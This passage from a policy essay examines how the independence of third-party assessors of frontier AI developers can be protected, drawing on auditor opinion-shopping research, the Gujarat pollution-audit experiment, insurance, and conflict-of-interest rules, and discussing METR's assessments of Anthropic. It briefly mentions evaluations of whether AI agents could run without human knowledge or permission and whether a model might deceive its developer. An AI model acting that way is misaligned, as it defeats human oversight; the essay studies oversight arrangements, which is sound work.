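These rules make it harder for either side to end an audit quietly. Even an auditor that would rather stay silent must confirm the company's account, contradict it or visibly refuse to comment. A similar rule for AI assessors would be most useful for those with a profit share, because they have the strongest financial reason to leave without explanation. The rule would have to override confidentiality clauses, since an assessor could not otherwise say that it left because security logs were missing.

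Companies can still evade the rules. The company writes the first account of what happened, and an auditor worried about its other clients may agree to a bland one. Disclosure also comes after the decision, so it discourages a dismissal only if investors or regulators are likely to react badly.

### Do companies gain by switching auditors?

Companies in trouble are more likely both to switch auditors and to deserve an unfavourable opinion, so the unfavourable opinions that often follow a switch do not show that switching does not help. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) accounts for this in data on British companies by estimating what opinion each company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about switching.

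Suppose, for example, that troubled companies that switch have a 40% chance of a warning but would have had a 50% chance if they had stayed. Healthy companies that stay have a 5% chance but would have had an 8% chance if they had switched. Companies that switch then receive warnings eight times as often as those that stay, even though both groups made the choice that reduced their chance of a warning.

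Lennox estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable audit opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about switching auditors. He concluded that they shopped for opinions successfully. The result depends on how well his model predicts opinions that no auditor ever gave. It also doesn't show that the favourable opinions were wrong, since a company may leave an auditor that is too pessimistic.

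Lennox later estimated, in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (2002), that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals by American companies between 1996 and 1998. The dismissals he attributed to shopping came significantly later in the reporting period, when managers may already have sensed what the auditor would write. These companies had to disclose auditor changes at the time, so disclosure did not stop the practice, though there might have been more of it without the rule.

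A committee of the board is supposed to protect the auditor from managers. *Opinion Shopping and the Role of Audit Committees*, which reviews American evidence from 19,273 yearly company records, reports that 85% of these committees took part in dismissal decisions. Yet companies often dismissed auditors against the committee's wishes. The same could happen under the White House accord, which relies on a board committee to receive the auditor's reports. In Webindia123's account of the accord's terms, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the committee has no stated power to block a dismissal.

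Switching auditors can also bring leniency on matters of detail. *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?* used hand-collected data from SEC filings to study changes in accounting estimates, such as how long a machine will last. After companies switched auditors, they made more and larger discretionary changes that raised their reported income. The companies that made these changes were also more likely to correct their accounts later. An AI developer might similarly look for an assessor that would rate a flaw as moderate, even if every assessor would mention it.

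Other research is more favourable to companies that switch. *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined American companies that moved between offices of the same accounting firm from 2000 to 2017. These companies avoided warnings about their survival, but those with a low risk of bankruptcy did so more often. They tended to choose offices that gave few false warnings, and their later accounts were of higher quality than those of companies that tried to avoid a warning and failed. Many were probably avoiding a warning that would have been mistaken.

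These studies would be hard to repeat for AI because there are so few frontier developers and no long record of standardised opinions. If a developer changes assessors and the new one reaches a different conclusion about the same model, outsiders often can't tell whether the new assessor is more lenient or more accurate. They would at least need to know that the developer had changed assessors.

### Fixed terms and rotation

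A fixed term protects an auditor from dismissal until it ends, and mandatory rotation then makes the client change auditors. If the auditor cannot be reappointed, a friendly report no longer earns it another contract. In the example of the missing logs, a qualified report would no longer cost the auditor $3 million. The next auditor might also notice what the previous one missed. If this raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 30%, the expected cost of silence would rise from $4 million to $6 million.

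But an auditor with no prospect of further work has less to lose from a bad reputation with that client, which is why Strausz's theory of certification favours long relationships. A new auditor also has to learn how the company works. In the United States, the lead partner on a listed company's audit must step down after five years, but the accounting firm can stay. The European Union generally requires listed companies and banks to change firms after ten years, though it allows some extensions.

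Research on mandatory rotation is mixed on whether a fresh view is worth the loss of experience. Rotating only the partner is a compromise, because the firm keeps its knowledge of the client. A departing partner may also take more care if a colleague will soon see the work.

Changing audit partners does not keep an audit independent if the client can influence who comes next. *Do audit clients successfully engage in opinion shopping* applied Lennox's method to switches between partners of the same audit firm, and found that companies used these switches to get more favourable opinions. Companies succeeded more often when they were important to the audit firm's income. In the successful cases, the new partners were more inclined to give clean opinions than the old ones, and the companies' earnings were of lower quality.

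For AI, this suggests that an embedded assessor the size of Accenture would need a rule about who chooses its next team, as well as a limit on how long one team can stay. Rotation between organisations would be harder. With only a handful of qualified assessors, a developer might soon return to one it had employed before, so each assessor would still have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

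Short contracts can discourage an assessor from publishing unwelcome findings, because its contract will soon be up for renewal. OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research last six weeks and four months respectively. Short pilots are sensible while both sides work out what is practical, but an assessor with a guaranteed term of several years could publish such findings without the risk of losing its contract soon afterwards.

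### What is public about exit terms in AI

Developers usually negotiate AI assessment contracts individually and rarely publish the terms. Outsiders therefore generally can't tell how much notice a developer must give to end a contract, whether it can cancel halfway through an assessment, or whether an assessor that resigns over missing evidence still gets paid.

The two-year confidentiality restrictions in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts covered the contract's own terms. A tester that resigned could probably have announced that it had left, but would have needed permission to explain a dispute over access. Transluce and Apollo Research have since won the right to describe limits on their work at OpenAI. That right would be most valuable after a dismissal, so it matters whether it continues once the contract ends.

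The published terms of the White House accord do not require a company to explain why it has replaced its auditor. A company could hire an auditor by the December deadline and replace it in January without giving a reason.

State laws add little on this point. Illinois requires independent audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

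The audit provisions in the version of SB 315 that one chamber passed contain no rule on replacing an auditor. Each report must list the people involved, so readers could notice a new auditor by comparing one year's report with the next, but they would not learn why the auditor changed. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, but if it dismisses the auditor before the report is finished, it has nothing to publish. A developer that expected a bad report could therefore dismiss the auditor and hire another in time for the yearly audit, and the public might never learn what the first auditor had found.

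The July text of the FRONTIER Act makes it harder for a developer to keep a report from the government by dismissing the assessor. An IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer could still guess the outcome from the assessor's questions and dismiss the assessor early, but it could not read the finished report first and then keep it from the government.

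## Payment through shared funds, assigned auditors and insurers

Sending developers' fees through a shared fund, as reformers often propose, changes little by itself. In the earlier invented example, an unfavorable report cost the fee-paid assessor an average of $3 million in future work. The assessor would lose just as much if the developer paid the same fee into a fund and still chose the assessor, and the loss would disappear only if someone else made that choice.

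It also matters who sets the fee and who checks the work. An assessor with a small fee can't afford thorough tests, while one with a generous guaranteed fee can do very little unless somebody repeats part of its work. The best evidence on changing all these arrangements comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1995 farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat sued the government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to have yearly audits, in addition to inspections by the state's pollution regulator. The plants hired and paid the auditors. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from the organisation that supported the experiment, reports that nobody involved thought the system worked.

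*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that already had safeguards like those people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for false reports. Yet the researchers heard from auditors and plants that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. The average price was about $480, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800. At those prices, many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

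The researchers and the regulator tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit, and most were textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a modest profit. The money came from research funds, not from the plants.
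3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the bottom quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and had placed 73% of them just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

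The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%, but auditors working under them still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where the engineers found only 14%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The result therefore can't be due to the more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

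The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the fall at 28%. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers limited the influence of those plants' extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

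Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what plants did where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, compared with over 70% when a reading was more than ten times the limit.

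Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and an incomplete estimate of what the plants spent on cleaning up.

### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Even with a central fund, plants would still look for lenient auditors unless auditors were assigned at random. A plant could also quietly pay a randomly assigned auditor for a better reading if there were no repeat checks. None of these measures would help if the fee were too low to cover the work.

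Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that checking itself mattered. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors who had recently had their work repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that engineers might visit those too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else may have changed at the same time.

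Paying auditors for accuracy also avoids a weakness of the bounty that Bova and colleagues modelled, because an auditor can earn the full amount even when a plant is clean.

Gujarat adopted the random assignment and the fixed fee in 2015, after waiting three years for the court's approval. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays the fee. But 3ie found that in 2019 officials were still reading the audit reports themselves and had not introduced repeat visits. The state had kept the cheaper parts of the package, and the experiment doesn't show that those parts work on their own. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme but made no changes.

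India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that go further on paper. They require auditors to be assigned at random and allow the government to regulate fees. Auditors working for the government may enter a site, take samples and demand documents. A designated agency monitors the auditors, and if an auditor's report conflicts with an official's, the official's report prevails.

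### Do pollution readings resemble AI risk?

Some AI measurements are at least as easy to repeat as a pollution reading. A second team can run the same hacking test, or send the same dangerous requests and count how many the model refuses. The team can use an identical saved copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions may have changed by the following week.

Repeat checks could make hiding flaws much riskier. Suppose an assessor falsifies three results, and another team has a 20% chance of repeating each one. That team has a 49% chance of repeating at least one. If a repeat always exposes the assessor, the expected penalty in the earlier example rises from $4 million to $9.8 million, which is more than the assessor could gain there under any kind of funding.

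Much of an AI assessment is judgment. Two careful teams can read the same evidence and disagree about whether a model might deceive its developer, and no instrument exists to settle the question. Paying assessors to agree with a second team would reward them for guessing what that team will say. It would be better to limit pay for accuracy to test scores and have other experts review the reasoning, without tying money to whether they agree.

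Another difficulty is that there may be too few qualified assessors to assign at random. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms. If only two organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and one has just finished working for the developer, only the other can be assigned. The developer would then know in advance who its assessor would be and could try to win its favour.

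In a typical year of the Gujarat experiment, about 30% of plants filed no audit, even though the regulator could close plants. A developer under a voluntary scheme can refuse an assigned assessor and release its model anyway. Random assignment protects an assessor from dismissal only if the developer has to accept the assessor it is assigned.

### A fund that the industry pays for

The plan in Tech Policy Press would have frontier developers finance an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial funding, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors could report attempted interference through a protected channel, and developers that retaliated would face penalties.

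Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At July 2025 spending levels, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million each, in the same range as what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

A voluntary fund still depends on its contributors. If six developers each paid $30 million and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income. The fund's managers might then choose a gentler assessor next time, even though no assessor had lost a client. Developers would also help write the rules on which assessors qualify, and those rules could exclude a demanding assessor before the selection began.

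A legal levy would stop developers from leaving a shared fund. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing. The amount raised would depend on what the government taxes. A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending to tax, while its cloud provider spends billions. A levy on revenue would be harder to avoid. OpenAI alone had annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. The larger sums in the table are illustrations.

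| Yearly revenue subject to the levy | Raised at 0.05% | Raised at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $500 million |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |

At the lower rate, OpenAI's contribution, based on its revenue from a year ago, would have matched CAISSI's entire budget. Embedded assessment costs far more. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year in it. Spending that much at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $2.4 billion a year, or 2.4% of $100 billion in revenue.

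A levy on revenue also gives the fund a small stake in the industry's sales. If a late release cost a developer $3 billion in revenue, a levy of 0.05% would raise $1.5 million less. The fund could avoid this by setting its budget first and then dividing it among developers, so that a delay at one company would change each developer's share but not the fund's total income.

### Assessors assigned by the government

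Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, combined pooled fees with assigned assessors in August 2026. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a blueprint for a federal law covering developers that spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun or completed at least one very large training run. The arrangements would change in three phases:

1. Government examiners do all the work, because there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet.
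2. The government and one licensed verifier both examine each area of risk. The developer chooses the verifier.
3. Two licensed verifiers examine each area. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

An area would move to a later phase only once the regulator certified that enough qualified verifiers existed. In the second and third phases, developers would pay for the verifiers' examinations through a fund run by the regulator. The law would also limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer and require verifiers and government teams to rotate.

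The government would keep doing some examinations in every phase, so that it could repeat the verifiers' work. It alone would judge whether a developer's safety rules were strict enough, while verifiers would only check whether the developer followed them.

Two reports on the same question could reveal leniency that a single report would not show. ARI wants any marked difference between them to trigger a review. Patterns across many reports would be even more informative. The blueprint lists five areas of risk, so six developers would produce 30 pairs of reports in each round. If chosen and assigned verifiers were equally strict, the chosen verifier's report should be the milder one in about half the pairs. Assuming the pairs were independent, it would be milder in 21 or more of the 30 by chance only about 2% of the time.

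In the third phase, however, a verifier that the government assigns this year may hope that the developer will choose it next year, and a harsh report could reduce its chances. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, since audit firms that also sold audits directly to other plants reported more honestly when the researchers assigned them. But those firms expected repeat checks and had many other possible clients.

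The table compares the main arrangements. Routing fees through a fund changes only the first column.

| Arrangement | Who provides the money | Who chooses the assessor | Who sets the fee | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Plant and auditor | Regulator, rarely |
| Gujarat experiment | Research funds | Lottery | Researchers | Engineering colleges |
| Gujarat since 2015 | Plant | Lottery | Regulator | Officials, on paper as of 2019 |
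| AI Assessment Fund | Developers | Fund | Fund, presumably | Accreditation bodies, eventually |
| ARI, third phase | Developers, through the regulator | Developer for one, government for the other | Left open | Government |

### What influence remains when fees are pooled

Nuclear companies in the United States pay for their regulator but can't choose it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission collects annual fees and hourly charges from them, and Congress sets its budget each year. An operator that dislikes an inspection therefore can't cut off the commission's funding.

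The industry can still lobby Congress over the total. A 2019 law capped the yearly fee for each operating reactor, which limits what the commission can collect regardless of its workload. Hourly charges also give companies a reason to object to long reviews, because every extra question adds to the bill.

Fees also do not protect the commission from politicians. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce its deadlines by capping the hourly fees it could recover. He dismissed one of its commissioners the following month. An AI assessor funded the same way would face the same kind of political pressure as CAISI, even if taxpayers paid little of the cost.

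Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviews of new medicines since 1992, and their fees now cover most of the cost. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million whether or not the agency approves the drug, which removes the most obvious incentive to approve it.

But the law that authorizes the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over how quickly it will work, and one of its goals is to act on 90% of standard applications within about ten months. The agency has a strong reason to reach an agreement because it could not pay many of its reviewers without the fees. Companies therefore have more influence over the timetable than over the decision on any single application.

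A timetable can still affect verdicts. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed their data. Deadlines also get useful medicines to patients sooner, and a late review of a safe AI model would likewise delay its benefits.

ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That is longer than the FDA's cycle, but developers could still use the renewal to bargain for quicker or narrower examinations. A permanent levy with a fixed formula would give them fewer chances to bargain, but it would be harder to correct if the formula worked badly.

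### Why an insurer wants an accurate report

An insurer that covers a developer's accidents loses money if its assessor misses a flaw. If the assessor exaggerates the risk, the insurer charges too much and may lose the customer. This is why AI Frontiers favours compulsory insurance, which would make insurers risk their own capital on the assessment.

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance cover, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Suppose a hidden flaw in a model has a 5% chance of causing an accident that uses up the whole policy. The expected claim is $15 million, so an insurer would gladly pay $3 million for a test that found the flaw. The insurer also collects much the same premium whether the model is released on time or late, so it doesn't have a shareholder's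 reason to rush the release.

The insurer can then act on the result. Its options include charging risky clients more, leaving them to bear part of any loss, and refusing cover unless they follow certain practices (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). If the law made cover compulsory, a developer that withheld its security logs might be unable to buy a policy and so unable to release its model.

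Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. That is most likely where companies are already too careless, for example because they could not pay for a disaster or are racing their rivals. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, and so has an interest in the conclusion, although the firm did not fund the article.

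An insurer with many clients may also pay for precautions that no single client would. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. A company that insures the whole street takes that benefit into account, while the owner ignores it. Similarly, an insurer may pay for safety research that several AI developers could use.

To get these benefits, Trout would require cover only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. He would forbid pure captives, which are insurers a company owns to cover itself. With a captive, the developer would still be choosing its own assessor.

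A mutual of AI developers would have a precedent in Germany. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into the safety-testing organisations known as TÜV. Members of a mutual help pay for each other's accidents, so each wants the others inspected properly. But each would also prefer cheap, undemanding inspections for itself, and a mutual of six AI developers might settle on those.

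### Where insurance fails

The largest losses are too big to insure. In the earlier example, an accident did $100 billion of damage to other people. A precaution that cut the chance of that accident by two percentage points would be worth $2 billion to them, but only $6 million to an insurer whose liability is capped at $300 million. The insurer would have good reason to buy an accurate report, but far too little to insist on expensive changes.

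CSIS warns that one faulty model could also lead to thousands of claims from unrelated customers at once, more like a pandemic than a series of car crashes. Many insurers are withdrawing instead of assessing the risk. More than 60 filed in 2026 to exclude AI from policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Specialist AI policies exist, but they pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

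Governments could cover risks that insurers will not. CSIS suggests a federal backstop modelled on the law for nuclear accidents, which combines private insurance with payments shared across the industry. Trout (2024) proposed that developers above a certain size pay the government directly for cover, at a price that reflects their risk. Officials, instead of insurers, would then need an accurate assessment of that risk, and would face political pressure to set a low price. Trout concedes that the financial argument does not hold for risks to human survival, because no government could pay for those either.

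Insurers also need a stable record of past damage to set prices, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* notes that none exists for a technology this new. The Institute for Law & AI explains that cyber insurers had the same problem because most organisations did not have to report attacks and kept them quiet. CSIS adds that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' precautions. It proposes a federal database of AI incidents, which would also help people judge whether past assessments were right.

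With so little data, competition between insurers can reward the least careful one. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 5% a year, and three insurers estimate it at 2%, 5% and 8%. For $300 million of cover, they would quote $6 million, $15 million and $24 million before costs. The developer takes the cheapest policy, so the insurer with the most optimistic assessor wins the business. Choosing on price then has the same effect as choosing a lenient assessor. The winning insurer has a 60% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its rivals may cut their prices long before anyone learns whose estimate was right. A single insurer would not have this problem, but it could overcharge, and a developer it treated unfairly could not switch to another.

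Insurers also care only about harm that their clients could have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, warn that insurance without liability probably won't make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a propaganda campaign used a model to mislead millions of voters, each victim's loss would be hard to prove and the developer might owe nothing. The insurer would then have no financial reason to test for that danger, however serious it was.

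Liability can even make an insurer prefer secrecy. Trout cites critics who found insurers encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid being held responsible. An honest report that describes a known flaw could help a victim win in court, so the insurer may want to read it but keep it from everyone else. A law that made insurance compulsory would have to require insurers to send their assessments to a regulator. Otherwise, insurers could be well informed without the public learning anything more.

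## Rules on conflicts of interest and oversight of assessors

An assessor's staff can have conflicts of interest through a spouse, a former employer or a job they hope to get, no matter who funds the assessor. Established professions therefore have rules that apply however the assessor is paid. Besides bans on contingent fees and shares, and the rotation of auditors, five kinds of rule are common.

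| Rule | Conflict it addresses | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Ties that readers cannot see | Vague wording, or a note that few people read |
| Recusal | One person's tie to the client | The person steps aside but still advises colleagues |
| Limit on income from one client | Fear of losing a big client | The firm counts its total income, though one office depends on the client |
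| Separation of auditing from consulting | Fear of losing other contracts, or judging one's own advice | The firm sells the advice through an affiliate or calls it part of the audit |
| Waiting period between jobs | Hope of a job, or loyalty to a former employer | The person takes a post or consulting contract that the rule does not name |

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work such as consulting and tax advice. In November 2001 Enron admitted overstating several years of profits, and a few weeks later it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about Enron, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

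In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Andersen kept the client. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an internal Andersen expert who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

A limit on income from one client, at least in its usual form, would not have helped in the case of Enron and its auditor, Andersen. International ethics rules for accountants set a warning level of 15% of a firm's fees for a listed client, and normally require the firm to resign if the client stays above that level for five years. Enron brought in only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. But it was the Houston office's biggest client, and David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had far more to lose than the firm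 did. A useful limit would have to be based on the office's income, or on the pay of the people who sign the report.

Separating auditing from consulting would have reduced Andersen's temptation to go easy on Enron, but not removed it. If a harsh report had made Enron 30 percentage points less likely to rehire Andersen, as in the earlier invented example, Andersen's expected loss would have been $15.6 million in yearly fees, or $7.5 million if it had earned only the audit fee. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which forbids auditors to sell their clients several services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems. The client's audit committee must approve most other services.

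Researchers disagree about whether consulting fees make audits worse. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other work managed their reported earnings more aggressively. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

A 15% limit on the share of an assessor's income that comes from any one developer would exclude some specialists but admit large firms that do a lot of other business with the developer. An assessor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord, and was paid the same by each, would break the limit because each would supply 17% of its income. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only 0.3%.

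Giving advice can also create a conflict of interest unrelated to fees. METR prototyped a way for developers to scale their planned safeguards to their models' measured abilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. When METR checks whether a model has crossed a threshold in such a policy, it is partly assessing its own approach. It understands the approach better than most assessors would, but it may be slower to see the flaws in it.

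### The revolving door

Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had worked for its auditor, Andersen. Sherron Watkins, an Enron employee who had also worked for Andersen, warned Enron's chairman about the company's accounts in August 2001, so auditors who join a client don't always protect their former colleagues.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. The company can avoid the rule by hiring the auditor into a less senior post.

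There is some evidence from credit ratings that the prospect of a future job affects judgments. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts who later joined a company they rated had given it more generous ratings before they left. But Kempf (2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of such a job could make analysts more careful. AI developers might likewise want to hire assessors who find flaws that others miss.

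The code of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants requires an auditor who is in talks to work for a client to tell her firm and leave the audit until the job is no longer a possibility.

People move in both directions between AI companies and the organizations that assess them. Curi reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at the evaluator METR, and some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in either direction.

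### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is the closest thing AI assessors have to a common set of rules. In a passage that Bak-Coleman quotes, it requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The quoted passage does not specify when a large fee becomes financial control, so a start-up that gets most of its income from one developer's fees could argue that it complies. The forum's later open letter on embedded assessors is clearer about payment, since it rules out any reward that depends on the findings.

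The standard also requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". A checklist breaks this duty into specific questions, including whether anyone on the evaluation staff also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Someone who left the developer last week or starts there next month can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He makes similar objections about competitors, relatives and donors.

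| Possible conflict | What the standard covers specifically | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past work | A current job with the developer or a direct competitor | A job or consulting contract that has just ended |
| Future work | The same question about current jobs | A job offer, or talks about one |
| Competitor's stake | Disclosure of a competitor's equity in the assessor | Control by a competitor, which it does not expressly forbid |
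| Relatives | Direct equity held by a spouse, equivalent partner or dependant | Shares that an evaluator has given to a sister |
| Donors | Nothing specific about their investments | A donor's shares in the developer |

The checklist has these gaps, but the general duty to disclose is broader than its questions. Talks about a job with the developer are plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an assessor that kept quiet about them would arguably break the standard even if it answered every question truthfully. The same applies if an evaluator does not disclose that their spouse sits on the developer's board, which a question about equity would not cover.

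Bak-Coleman's argument is stronger on ties to competitors, for which the standard requires only disclosure. A developer could control an assessor that examines its rival without the assessor breaking the rule on control. Such a tie would encourage the assessor to be harsh, which readers may not expect. Anthropic, for example, has invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, though nothing public suggests that the investment gives Anthropic control. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology have stricter rules for writing medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects.

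He also gives two cases of people who had recently worked for the company they helped assess. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on how AI can persuade people later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job. Neither case shows that a finding was wrong, but a simple question about work in the past few years would have made readers aware of both.

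### METR's policy and its assessment of Anthropic

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in each report. This policy and METR's refusal of developers' money deal fairly well with conflicts arising from payments and individuals' ties, but less well with those arising from its need to stay on good terms with developers.

METR was unusually open about that need in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so one that disliked METR's private findings could have left without the public learning why.

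METR said its working relationships with the companies had affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is often good editing, but an assessor is more likely to judge a claim weak when publishing it would upset a company it depends on.

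METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good test of the ordinary rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team spent eleven weeks inside the company, did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

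One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman points out that METR still answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. The answer was literally correct, and his source for the talks is METR's own list of disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. But the accountants' code would have required the evaluator to leave the team.

The estimate depended a good deal on judgment. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on METR's analytical choices, and was 1.4 times when other developers' models were included. METR published these alternatives and called its estimate highly uncertain, which makes it harder for one person's preferences to shape the result unnoticed. But because of Anthropic's redactions, readers had to trust the evaluators more than they would in a study that anyone could repeat. An evaluator's possible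 future job at the company matters most when readers have to rely on that trust.

It isn't obvious which answer would have pleased Anthropic. The company was preparing to list its shares, and rapid progress attracts investors but also strengthens the case for regulation. The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was also mixed. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

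METR had criticized the previous risk report more bluntly in May. Among other faults, it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left out such criticisms, though readers cannot tell from them what METR would have written if it had no ties to the company.

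Gyges argues that stricter conflict rules would not be enough, because METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Removing one evaluator from the team would not solve either problem.

### Few qualified people

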